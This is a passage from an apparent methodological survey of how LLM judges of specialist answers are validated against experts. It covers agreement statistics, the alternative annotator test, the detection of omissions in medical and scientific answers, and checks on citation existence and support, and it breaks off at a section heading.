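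The three misses still matter for the study's results. Zhang and Coston count a response as misleading if it claims to estimate the right quantity but either its code doesn't or its explanation misdescribes the code. By the judge's labels, only 7 of 1,800 responses from newer models were misleading, across four kinds of prompt. If the judge misses inaccurate explanations in about 3% of responses, and even a few of those responses also claim to estimate the right quantity, the true number could be several times higher.

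Rare errors also make κ hard to compare between studies. Suppose a judge flags 90% of faulty answers and clears 90% of sound ones. Its κ is 0.80 if half of the answers are faulty but 0.32 if only 3% are, even though its accuracy on each kind of answer is the same. Researchers should therefore report the judge's accuracy on faulty and sound answers separately.

Researchers can also choose a more balanced sample. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* drew 15 items from each of nine models for each kind of verdict and spread them evenly over the judge's own grades, so that common grades didn't dominate. The paper acknowledges a drawback: the results describe this sample, not the judge's average agreement in ordinary use.

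### Why researchers compare judges with other experts

Specialised questions often have no answer key, and experts disagree about the answers, so the usual benchmark for a judge is inter-expert agreement, which is how often experts agree with each other on the same items. A judge can exceed this benchmark. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, and that each expert independently picks the right one 80% of the time. Two experts then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions. A judge as accurate as one expert also agrees with each expert 68% of the time, while a flawless judge would reach 80%. In this simple model, a judge that only matches inter-expert agreement is therefore about as good as one more expert.

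The judge's agreement and the experts' agreement also have to be measured the same way. The majority vote of five such experts is right 94% of the time, so a judge that is only as good as one expert would agree with the majority on 77% of the questions. Comparing that 77% with the 68% agreement between pairs of experts would make the judge look better than an expert.

Three studies have found judges that agree with experts as well as the experts agree with each other. Two are the benchmark on scientific laws and *The Alien Space of Science*, which compared AI-written research reports. The third is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in law and finance. Professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task, and a judge decides whether an answer meets each one.

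| Verdict | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific laws: does a formula written from memory match the published one? | κ 0.77 ± 0.11 | κ 0.76 (pairs range from 0.62 to 0.88) |
| Scientific laws: does a proposed law meet each scientific requirement? | κ 0.82 ± 0.05 | κ 0.87 (0.82 to 0.91) |
| Scientific laws: how much of a hidden law does a formula recover? | weighted κ 0.84 ± 0.05 | weighted κ 0.84 (0.74 to 0.90) |
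| Research reports: which of two is better? | 68% (95% interval 54–80%) | 58% |
| Law and finance: does the answer meet the criterion? | κ 0.605 (GPT-4.1) | κ 0.589 |

The results on scientific laws are the most detailed. The researchers accept a judge if its κ falls within the range of κ values for the ten pairs of experts. This standard is generous because the two experts who agreed least set the bottom of the range. The comparison also favors the judge, because it is compared with the majority of five experts while the experts are compared with each other in pairs. Even with this advantage, the judge only just reaches the bottom of the range on scientific requirements, so it is probably a little worse than a typical expert there. Comparing the judge with individual experts is fairer, and its agreement with them was still good, ranging from 0.66 to 0.88 across the three kinds of verdict.

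The result for research reports is much less certain. The researchers recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI, and each compared one pair of reports. Five people compared each of the ten pairs, and the automatic judge matched the majority on eight. Under the simple model above, 58% agreement between experts would mean that each is right 70% of the time, and 68% agreement with the judge would mean that the judge is right 95% of the time. But at the lower end of the interval the judge would be right only 60% of the time, and at the upper end more than 100%, which is impossible. Ten pairs are too few to establish whether this judge is better or worse than an expert.

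In law and finance, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several judges grade answers to 101 tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini did about as well as GPT-4.1, with a κ of 0.603, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.535. The experts' κ was 0.589, lower than GPT-4.1's, but their macro F1, which averages a rater's success on the two labels, was 0.813, higher than GPT-4.1's 0.802. The order depends on the statistic, so the difference is too small to matter. It is more surprising that the experts' κ was so low, since the criteria were supposed to be objective enough for most readers to agree on.

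### When matching the experts means little

A judge can match a panel because both are noisy. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) simulated panels of human raters and let a judge replace one rater if this lowered the panel's agreement only slightly. A judge that answered at random never passed when the humans' agreement, corrected for chance, was above 0.1. Below that level it began to pass, since there was little agreement to lose. They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Their real datasets included people's preferences between generated videos, where agreement was 0.04, and between synthetic voices, where it was 0.01. A judge that passes on such data is no worse than another human rater, whose ratings would add little.

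A judge can also reach the experts' verdict for reasons other than theirs. In the set of news summaries, Calderon and colleagues found that a small open model, Mistral 7B, matched or beat a random expert on consistency 87% of the time, against about 45% for the other models. Mistral gave a 5 nearly as often as the experts did, while the other models gave it only about 30% of the time. A judge can match the experts in this way without being able to spot an inconsistent summary. Researchers can test for this by asking the judge and the experts to mark the passage that decided their grade. They can also edit the answers, as Chen and colleagues did with scientific claims, and check whether the judge's verdict changes when it should.

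If the experts and the judge share a bias, such as a preference for long and confident answers, no agreement statistic will reveal it. Omar and colleagues call this a limitation of every test that relies on human labels. Researchers can partly check for shared bias by including some answers with known errors and seeing whether the experts and the judge both miss them.

The choice of systems can also determine whether a judge passes. In Hwang and colleagues' random setting, the same judge fell short of inter-expert agreement on answers from the two best systems but exceeded it on answers from a strong system and a weak one.

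### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues use the comparison with experts as a formal test of whether a judge may replace human raters. The test needs at least three raters who label the same random sample of answers. The researchers suggest a sample of 50 to 100 answers, with a minimum of 30.

1. Leave out one rater. On each answer, measure how well the judge matches the remaining raters, and how well the rater who was left out matches them. For categories, the measure is the share of remaining raters who gave the same label. For numerical scores, it is the typical distance from their scores.
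2. Calculate ρᶠ, the share of answers on which the judge matched the others at least as well as the missing rater did. Then calculate ρʰ, the share on which the missing rater did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρᶠ is significantly greater than ρʰ − ε. The margin ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper than a person. For each answer, let d be 1 if only the human did at least as well, −1 if only the judge did, and 0 for a tie. The test statistic is t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n), where d̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of d over n answers. A sufficiently negative t counts as a win for the judge.
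4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct for having run several tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate ω, the share of raters against whom the judge won. If ω is at least 0.5, the judge may replace human raters.

For example, three physiologists and the judge decide whether an answer is accurate enough for a textbook. Two of the physiologists and the judge reject it, and the third physiologist accepts it. When the third physiologist is left out, the judge agrees with both of the remaining two and the third agrees with neither, so the judge does better on this answer. When either of the first two is left out, the judge ties with that physiologist because both rejected the answer.

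The result depends heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose the judge does better than an expert on 20 of 100 answers, does worse on 25 and ties on 55. With ε at 0.2 the p-value is about 0.014, and if the figures are the same for all three experts, the judge passes. With ε at 0.1 the p-value is about 0.23, and the judge fails. In the researchers' experiments, almost every judge passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost every judge failed when it was below 0.05.

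The larger allowance for experts is hard to justify in science or medicine. Replacing experts saves money, but people usually hire them because mistakes can do serious harm. The researchers list the harm from mistakes among the reasons for choosing a different ε, and they suggest requiring a higher winning rate when the stakes are high. A team validating a judge for specialist answers should choose ε for its own decision before it sees the results.

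Calderon and colleagues tested six models as judges. With plain prompts, none passed on the chat comparisons by Zheng and colleagues, the source of the claim that judges match people over 80% of the time. The models are from 2024, so this failure doesn't apply to current judges. On other datasets, results varied by dimension. On images of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On replies to queer teenagers seeking support, all six models passed on sensitivity and failed on four of the ten dimensions.

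The test works poorly when labels are skewed. If 89% of the right scores are 5, a judge that always gives 5 passes because it ties so often. The researchers correct for this by weighting each answer in inverse proportion to how common its label is, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. They also offer a version for teams with only one expert, which tests whether the judge matches the expert better than non-experts do. This version is easy to misuse because a team can make the judge look good by recruiting non-experts who judge poorly.

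Requiring the same people to label every answer is a problem for specialist work, where each expert may be qualified to judge only some of the questions. Omar and colleagues remove this requirement with a test that repeatedly draws a sample of answers with three human labels each, replaces one label per answer with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's α, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among any number of raters. By default, the judge passes if disagreement (1 − α) rises by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. For instance, if the humans' α is 0.60, it may fall to 0.56.

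They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 with the best prompt for each. One set of images had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine judge set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works on simple labels, but none of the 20 datasets contains long scientific answers. The test also requires three labels per answer, so it couldn't be applied to Hwang and colleagues' study of deep experts, which had one specialist per question.

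### What a validation report should state

Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe the raters and their instructions, report how well the raters agree with each other, and explain their choice of ε. Taken with the problems above, this suggests a minimum for any report on a judge of specialist answers:

- The experts' qualifications, what they saw and what they had to decide, along with the judge's model version and prompt.
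- How the researchers chose the answers, which systems wrote them, and how close those systems are in quality.
- How often the experts used each label, and how ties counted.
- Judge–expert and inter-expert agreement on the same items, with the same statistic and both calculated between individual raters. Agreement with the majority can be an additional figure.
- Separate results for each dimension, such as completeness or citation support.
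- A table of errors in each direction, like the one for the 105 explanations. For numerical scores, the mean difference and the share of answers that the judge scored too high or too low.
- Confidence intervals for all of these figures. If an answer has several labels, researchers should resample whole answers, because labels on the same answer are not independent. The benchmark on scientific laws did this for its 892 checks of scientific requirements, which came from only 135 submissions.
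- The standard the judge had to meet, and whether the researchers set it in advance.

The number of faulty answers in the sample matters as much as its total size. If a judge catches 27 of 30 errors, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 73% to 98%. If only 3% of answers contain an error, a random sample needs about 1,000 answers to include 30 faulty ones. Most teams will therefore have to search for faulty answers or plant errors, and they should report which they did, because planted errors may be easier for a judge to catch than natural ones.

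## Testing the judge on completeness

Omissions are harder for a judge to catch than false statements, because the judge has to know what the answer should have contained. It then has to decide whether each omission matters, since every answer leaves something out.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much harder it is for judges to detect omissions than additions or alterations. They paired complete notes of medical consultations with flawed copies. In 293 pairs the copy lacked a fact, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. Eight versions of a GPT-based judge read each note beside the transcript of the consultation. They gave the flawed copy the lower mark in 79–94% of the pairs with an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% of the pairs with an omission, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. These judges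 could not reason before answering. When the researchers let one of them reason at length, its result on omissions rose from 57% to 67% in a smaller set of pairs. The researchers planted all the errors, and they build evaluation tools commercially.

People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and roughly the same share of planted errors. An expert who only reads an answer and reports what is missing is therefore a weak reference standard, and a judge that flags a gap the expert didn't mention may be right.

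Deciding which gaps matter is also difficult. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details in the consultations, their agreement was low (κ = 0.18). Another pair of models, using a written rubric, reached 0.66 on a larger set of details.

### Three definitions of completeness

A third answer to the question about red leaves might read, "The chlorophyll breaks down, and anthocyanins turn the leaf red." Whether it is complete depends on the definition of completeness.

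Coverage of a reference answer is the easiest definition of completeness to automate. If Answer B is the reference, a judge needs no knowledge of botany to find that the new answer omits the yellow carotenoids and the fact that the leaf makes most of its anthocyanins in autumn. But the reference may itself be incomplete or include things nobody needs. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes from two public collections against the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts.

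When completeness is measured as coverage of listed criteria, experts can leave off the list whatever they consider unnecessary, such as the carotenoids. The new answer passes two of the three items on the checklist for this question, which gives a score of 67%. That score depends on how finely the experts split the items, and it doesn't show which item is missing.

By one definition from medicine, an answer is complete if it has no harmful omissions, meaning missing facts that could lead a patient to do something unsafe or delay care. The leaf answer is complete by this standard, since not knowing when a leaf makes its pigment harms nobody. Researchers who want to apply this definition to scientific answers have to say what counts as harm, such as a reader drawing a wrong conclusion or setting up an experiment that can't work.

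A judge that applies one definition will disagree with experts who apply another, even if both do so perfectly.

### Can judges tell complete answers from incomplete ones?

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested judges on two collections of answers to health questions.

- **MedExpert** contains 108 questions that clinicians wrote about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, each with answers from five models. Clinicians listed the omissions in every answer and graded the harm they could do. An answer counted as complete if it had no omissions or only mild ones, and 34% of the answers were incomplete.
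- **HealthBench** contains 5,000 synthetic health conversations and criteria that clinicians wrote for judging the replies. The researchers used 1,281 single questions from lay people, with the "ideal" answer that the dataset supplies for each. An answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of the criteria. By this standard, 77% of the "ideal" answers were incomplete, which suggests that the standard is demanding.

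The judges used three kinds of rubric: a three-point scale (an important omission, a minor one, or none), a five-point scale that described the potential harm at each level, and a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for each question. On HealthBench the judges received the clinicians' criteria, but on MedExpert they wrote their own, about six per question. The researchers also tried both scales with a longer prompt that included graded examples and instructions to search for missing information step by step.

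Three models served as judges: Llama 3.3-70B, an open general-purpose model; OpenBioLLM-70B, an open model with extra biomedical training; and GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The table gives each judge's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, counting ties as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and a judge that guesses has 0.5.

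| Rubric | HealthBench: Llama | HealthBench: OpenBioLLM | HealthBench: GPT-5 Mini | MedExpert: Llama | MedExpert: OpenBioLLM | MedExpert: GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Three-point scale, longer prompt | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Five-point scale | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Five-point scale, longer prompt | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
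| Checklist | 0.91 (circular) | 0.85 (circular) | 0.93 (circular) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Apart from the three circular results, the values run from 0.49 to 0.66. The biomedical training didn't help. A judge this weak can't usefully sort answers for review either. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read more than 90% of all answers.

HealthBench includes clinicians' criteria but no scores for the "ideal" answers, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 decide which criteria each answer met. The checklist results are circular because the three judges then did the same job with the same criteria. Their high AUC shows that they apply a given list much as GPT-4.1 does, not that they would agree with a clinician, and DeLucia and colleagues leave that result out of their conclusions about discrimination. The other HealthBench figures also use GPT-4.1's verdicts, so only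 MedExpert compares the judges with verdicts that come directly from people.

### A stricter judge is not a more discerning one

The longer prompt and the finer rubrics seemed to help a great deal by some measures. With the three-point scale on HealthBench, Llama flagged only 4% of the incomplete answers at first, but 47% with the longer prompt. However, the share of its flags that were correct fell from 95% to 85%. Since only 23% of the answers were complete, this means the share of complete answers it wrongly flagged rose from about 1% to about 28%.

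Llama had mostly become stricter. A judge calls an answer incomplete when its score falls below a threshold. Prompting the judge to search for gaps lowers the scores of complete and incomplete answers alike, so more of both fall below the threshold. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if they all drop by the same amount. DeLucia and colleagues report that AUC stayed flat, which slightly oversimplifies the results. With this change, Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58, and no prompt or rubric helped consistently.

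Using a checklist it wrote itself, GPT-5 Mini caught nearly every incomplete answer on MedExpert, but only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete. Since 34% of all the answers were incomplete, it must have flagged nearly every answer.

This is also a reason to distrust the F1 score, which combines the share of incomplete answers that a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The best F1 in the study, excluding the circular condition, was 0.52 on MedExpert and 0.83 on HealthBench. A judge that flagged every answer would score 0.51 and 0.87.

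### Same verdict, different omissions

DeLucia and colleagues also compared the reasons for the verdicts. When the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, the judge listed all or nearly all of the omissions the clinician identified in only 24.6% of cases, some in 45.2%, and none in 30.2%. This comparison was lenient because it didn't penalize the judge for extra criticisms.

In one case, a pregnant woman had asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn her against weights that could drop on her abdomen. The judge marked the answer incomplete because it didn't say when to stop exercising and seek care, or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). Both gave the answer a low score, so a study of scores alone would have counted this as a success. Rewriting the answer on the judge's advice would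 have made it longer without adding the warning the clinician wanted.

When only the judge called an answer incomplete, it was usually (50–81% of cases, depending on the rubric) because of a gap that the clinician considered inessential. Some judges also marked answers incomplete for lacking detail that a doctor might need but a patient wouldn't. When only the clinician called an answer incomplete, the judge had usually (49–77%) shown no sign of detecting the missing fact. For the three-point scale, the longer prompt reduced these misses from 77% to 50%. But cases in which the judge detected the gap and rated it unimportant rose by 27 percentage points, so the reduction in misses was mostly offset by more errors about importance.

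These percentages are less reliable than they look. GPT-5 Mini did the sorting and was also one of the three judges, so it sometimes compared its own explanation with the clinician's. It was instructed to treat the clinician as right and to use the category for debatable clinician complaints "sparingly". It used that category in fewer than 0.1% of cases, but given those instructions, the low rate is poor evidence that the clinicians' complaints were sound. There is also no figure for how often two clinicians would name the same omission, so it is unclear how low 24.6% is.

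The researchers say they excluded the circular condition from this comparison, but they report 27,135 pairs of explanations, and the other conditions could supply at most 23,472. This suggests that they included it. If so, the overlap in the other conditions is probably even lower than 24.6%, because judges that had the clinicians' criteria should have found the clinicians' omissions more easily.

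The choice of models limits the study more than any of this. None of the three was among the strongest available by late 2026, and newer models may be better at identifying what an answer should contain. Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer judges, including a Gemini model, but they used planted omissions and a different task. Neither study establishes whether the best current judges would also perform near chance on MedExpert.

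### Completeness beside other dimensions

A study of eye care suggests that completeness is harder for the same judge to grade than other dimensions. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026), four models answered 400 questions from comments on YouTube videos. Two models graded the answers against an ophthalmologist's reference answers, and another model broke ties. That ophthalmologist and a trainee then graded 640 of the answers.

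On completeness, the judge agreed less with the ophthalmologist (κ = 0.44) and the trainee (κ = 0.47) than the two doctors agreed with each other (κ = 0.57). On accuracy, the judge agreed more with the ophthalmologist (κ = 0.79) and the trainee (κ = 0.75) than the doctors did with each other (κ = 0.66), and the same was true of empathy.

This happened even though the definition of completeness was undemanding. An answer got full marks if it addressed every explicit medical question in the comment, even if it left out something the patient ought to know. Bulla and colleagues think the graders differed over which parts of a rambling comment were questions rather than background. If so, agreeing on a list of questions first would have removed much of the disagreement, both among the doctors and between the doctors and the judge.

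The gap between 0.79 and 0.44 probably exaggerates the difference between the dimensions, because the researchers balanced the sample for accuracy but not for completeness, and balance raises κ. The comparison with the doctors' own agreement avoids this problem.

Kong, Joshi and Karimi (2025), in *CAIRNS*, found a similar pattern in a scientific field. Their system answers questions about how farmers can adapt to climate change. They compared six commercial models' ratings with experts' ratings on seven dimensions. Agreement was relatively high for citations and structure, and lowest for comprehensiveness and for specificity, which includes whether the advice fits the place the farmer asked about. A judge can assess structure from the answer alone, but has to know the region and its crops to see what the advice lacks.

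Kong and colleagues responded by giving more weight to the judges that agreed better with experts on each dimension. But the weights for each dimension add up to one, so they don't show whether all the judges are poor. For example, two judges with κ of 0.05 and 0.10 get the same weights as two with 0.40 and 0.80. Comprehensiveness is the one dimension on which plain Gemini, without any sources, outscored their system (2.60 against 2.50 out of 3), and with judges this unreliable, it is hard to know whether the system really leaves more out. Agreement among the judges wouldn't resolve this. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a test of systems that write literature reviews, two judges agreed well with each other even on dimensions where they matched experts poorly.

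### What a list of expected content changes

Judges do better when they are told what to look for. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) had a judge grade 100 answers using the relevant passage of UK public health guidance and a reference answer, and two expert reviewers graded the same answers. For *PULSAR* (2026), a system that answers questions about business documents, three experts re-scored answers to 15 questions against a list of 64 expected facts.

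| Study | What the judge had | κ on completeness, judge with experts | κ on completeness, experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla and colleagues | Reference answer | 0.44 and 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Feldman and colleagues | Guidance passage and reference answer | 0.57 and 0.59 | 0.76 |
| *PULSAR* | List of expected facts | 0.79–0.81 (weighted) | 0.84–0.96 (weighted) |

The rows cannot be compared with each other because the scales and the material differ. Within each row, the judge agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other, though the gap is small for *PULSAR*.

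Fox and colleagues tested the effect of a list more directly, on 151 of their pairs. Their judge ranked the note with the omission below the complete one 57% of the time. This rose to 63% when the prompt included a list of the transcript's facts, and to 79% when the judge was asked to check the note for each fact instead of giving one overall score. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking about one fact at a time.

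Even the most sensitive usable method in the study, a single prompt that told the judge to list the facts and check each one, flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission, along with 6% of the complete ones. On real notes from commercial products, it flagged 85% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44% of those that a panel had cleared. Checking facts one by one also made the judge worse at noticing additions, because an invented detail doesn't remove any fact from the list. A team that uses such a checklist needs a separate check for errors.

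Experts may not have to write every list by hand. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences of a patient's record clinicians include in their summaries. It then looks for the most important sentences that an AI-written summary does not cover. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries without knowing which method had found them. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, against 3.3 for a method in which a language model judged importance. Requiring only one of two clinicians to confirm an omission is a lenient standard, and a model trained this way will also learn to overlook whatever clinicians habitually leave out.

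### A procedure for testing completeness

These results suggest a test that separates knowing what belongs in an answer from checking whether it is there.

1. **List the content first.** At least two experts write down, separately, what a good answer to each question should contain, before they see any answer. An answer that reads well can otherwise set the terms on which they judge it. They then merge their lists and record where they differed.
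2. **Mark each item as essential or optional.** The experts need a written rule for this, such as "without it, the reader would draw a wrong conclusion". For the leaf question, the timing of the anthocyanins might be essential and the carotenoids optional.
3. **Check the answers item by item.** The experts mark each item as present, partly present or absent. If an answer reminds them of something that their list lacks, they add it and label it as a late addition.
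4. **Run the judge with and without the list.** In one run the judge sees only the question and the answer, and has to name the omissions itself. In the other it gets the experts' list. If it does well only with the list, it can check answers to questions for which experts have written one, but it can't replace them on new questions.
5. **Compare the omissions as well as the scores.** A person should match the judge's omissions to the experts', without knowing which came from whom. If the experts find 40 essential omissions and the judge names 60, of which 20 match, the judge has found half of what matters. The experts should then look at the other 40, because some may be real gaps that they missed.
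6. **Don't average away an essential omission.** In the study by Fox and colleagues, complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, so a cut-off on the average caught only 7.6% of the flawed notes. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, from the same verdicts and with the same rate of false alarms.
7. **Plant some omissions, and check that they are real.** Pairs of answers that differ by one fact show whether the judge reacts to its absence. Removing a fact is harder than it sounds. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 55 of 126 attempts failed, mostly because the fact survived somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally.

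## Testing the judge on citations

Checking a citation should be easier than checking for completeness, because the judge can compare a claim with a source instead of having to work out what is missing. But a single "citation score" can hide four questions, and a judge may handle some of them much better than others:

- Does the source exist?
- Does it support the claim?
- Is it the right source for the field?
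- Can the reader open it, find the relevant passage and use it?

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, similarly distinguishes between a source that exists, one that supports the claim, and one that is adequate for the user's purpose. It warns that showing citations often establishes only that the sources exist, and sometimes not even that.

### Precision and recall in a three-claim answer

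Most benchmarks measure support with citation precision and citation recall, as in the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues studied:

citation precision = citations that fully or partly support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims

Suppose an answer about autumn leaves makes three claims and cites four sources.

| Claim | Cited source | Support |
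|---|---|---|
| Chlorophyll breaks down in autumn. | Source 1 | Full |
| The red comes from anthocyanins, most of which the leaf makes in autumn. | Source 2 | Partial (it covers the pigment but not the timing) |
| The loss of chlorophyll also uncovers yellow carotenoids. | Source 3 | Full |
| The same claim about carotenoids | Source 4 | None (it is about leaf shape) |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Two of the three claims have full support, so recall is 67%. Hwang and colleagues calculate precision for each claim before averaging, which gives (1 + 1 + ½) / 3 = 83%.

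Recall also depends on which sources count towards a claim. Suppose Source 1 covers the timing of the anthocyanins. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for systems that write literature reviews, also counts sources cited one sentence before or after the claim, so the second claim passes and recall is 100%. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) accepts support from any source cited anywhere in the answer. A validation report therefore has to state the rule, and the experts have to follow the same one as the judge.

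Neither measure depends on whether the claim is true. The wrong answer from the first section, that the red pigment was in the leaf all summer, would score 100% on both if it cited a gardening blog with the same mistake. Precision also ignores claims without citations, so an answer with one sound citation and twenty uncited claims has perfect precision.

### Checking that the source exists

A program can do most of this work by opening the links. For their climate benchmark, Huebscher and colleagues ran the models without web search and told them to give a link for every piece of evidence. The models invented 10–25% of their references, with OpenAI's o3 at the top of that range. When the researchers also required images, the models invented 50–80% of the image links.

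A link can fail to open even when the source is real. Up to half of the sources were inaccessible to the researchers' checker, for instance because of a paywall. Claude Opus 4.1 had by far the most valid citations but also the highest share behind paywalls, probably because it cited more peer-reviewed papers. A judge that treats inaccessible sources as bad could therefore penalise the system with the best references. The researchers avoided this by telling the judge which links were invalid and which were valid but inaccessible.

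Dead links also need a second check, since the page may once have existed. Wu and colleagues looked up samples of invalid links in a web archive and found earlier copies of at most 6.5%, so the models had probably invented most of the rest. Models without web access produced working links only 40–70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search didn't have this problem, but about 30% of its statements still lacked support. These models date from early 2024, but it still matters that search can fix invented links without fixing unsupported claims.

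A working link can still lead to the wrong paper, so the program should also compare the title, authors and year with a bibliographic database. Books may need more manual checking. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* reports that about 62% of article citations were fully verified in one GPT-5 set-up, compared with 36% of book citations.

An LLM judge that reads only the answer is a poor substitute for these checks. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) damaged the reference list of one answer in each of up to 169 pairs and measured how much this reduced four open-weight judges' preference for that answer. Wrong years or scrambled titles reduced it by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the links, so that titles no longer matched their web addresses, reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. Every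 judge also penalised wrong past years more than future years, although a paper from the future can't exist. The judges reacted to odd-looking lists, and may have penalised sources that seemed old, but they didn't reliably check whether the references were real.

### Checking that the source supports the claim

In Hwang and colleagues' main study, the raters chose five to eight central claims from each report and checked their citations, while the judge chose its own claims, so the two can disagree even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose a report contains 30 claims and five of them, all in the background section, lack support. A rater who checks six central claims finds nothing wrong, but a judge that checks all 30 measures citation recall at 83%.

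In a follow-up, the researchers recruited 15 people with expertise in language processing and AI to assess 80 claims from the reports. Each person saw a claim, its citations and excerpts from the cited sources, and was told to call the claim fully supported only if the sources supported every part of it. The judge agreed with them 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported (citation recall) and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim (citation precision). In the main study, agreement was 53–63% for recall and about 50% for precision.

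Giving both sides the same claims probably explains part of the rise, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier figures measure agreement on which of two reports was better, with ties allowed. The later ones measure agreement on a yes-or-no question, where chance agreement is usually higher. The raters were also different people. With 80 claims, the 95% interval around 69% runs from about 59% to 79%.

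In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not. If each claim was assessed once, that happened for about 21 of the 80 claims, while the researcher accepted about four that the judge did not. The judge would therefore put citation recall about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers would.

The researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. Excluding Elicit raised agreement to 75% on full support and 81% on single citations. Some of the disagreement was therefore about what a claim meant, and a better judge or a better source would not fix that.

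This result is also limited because the excerpts came from the systems under test, so the judge and the researcher could agree that an excerpt supports a claim even if the rest of the paper qualifies it. A judge with too little text can also miss support that exists. Patel and colleagues had only titles and abstracts for the sources cited in human-written literature reviews, and they warn that their automatic scores understate how well those reviews are supported. They estimate from a small manual check that 90% of the citations were sound.

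### Doctors and the SourceCheckup judge

Wu and colleagues found higher agreement in medicine. Their system, SourceCheckup, uses GPT-4 to split an answer into single statements and compare each one with the text of every cited web page. Three US-licensed doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources, taken from GPT-4's answers to 72 questions. The judge's verdict matched the doctors' majority verdict on 88.0% of the pairs, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average.

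The judge matched the majority on 88.0% of the pairs, which makes it about as good as one doctor, or slightly worse. A majority is easier to match than one person, and in the simple model from the section on agreement, another doctor of the same ability would match the majority on about 90% of the pairs.

The doctors' labels also may not have been independent of the judge's decisions. According to one passage in the paper, the doctors decided for themselves whether the source supported the statement. According to another, they scored whether the judge's decision was correct, which suggests they saw it first. If they did, some of the agreement may be deference to the judge. A later version of the study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), appeared in *Nature Communications*.

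Splitting the answers into statements may have helped too. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 split a sentence giving the rate of a disease for men and for women into two statements. If a source gives only the men's rate, it only partly supports the original sentence, but each of the two statements has a clear verdict. GPT-4 seems to have split the answers well. A doctor found that all 330 statements from the 72 answers were faithful to the text, and that only six statements were missing. Research reports contain longer arguments, so a team would have to check the splitting again for those.

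### A rubric can make the judge careless about support

The list of expected content recommended in the previous section can make a judge worse at checking citations. Huebscher and colleagues instructed their judge to treat claims without references as non-existent. When the prompt included the question's rubric, the judge still often gave high scores to unsupported statements that matched it. Without the rubric, the judge applied the rule more strictly. The researchers noticed this trend in the judge's explanations and give no figure for it. It is plausible, though, because the judge can see from the rubric that a statement is correct before it looks for a source. Checking citations and completeness separately, with the rubric only in the completeness check, should avoid the problem.

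When the judge rated citations as a separate dimension, it ranked the systems much as the experts did. Both put Claude Opus 4.1 first, the human-edited answers fourth and o3 last of five. They differed only on the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge and the experts agreed much more closely on citations than on overall rankings, though comparing only five systems is a weak test.

### Do raters reward support or just the presence of citations?

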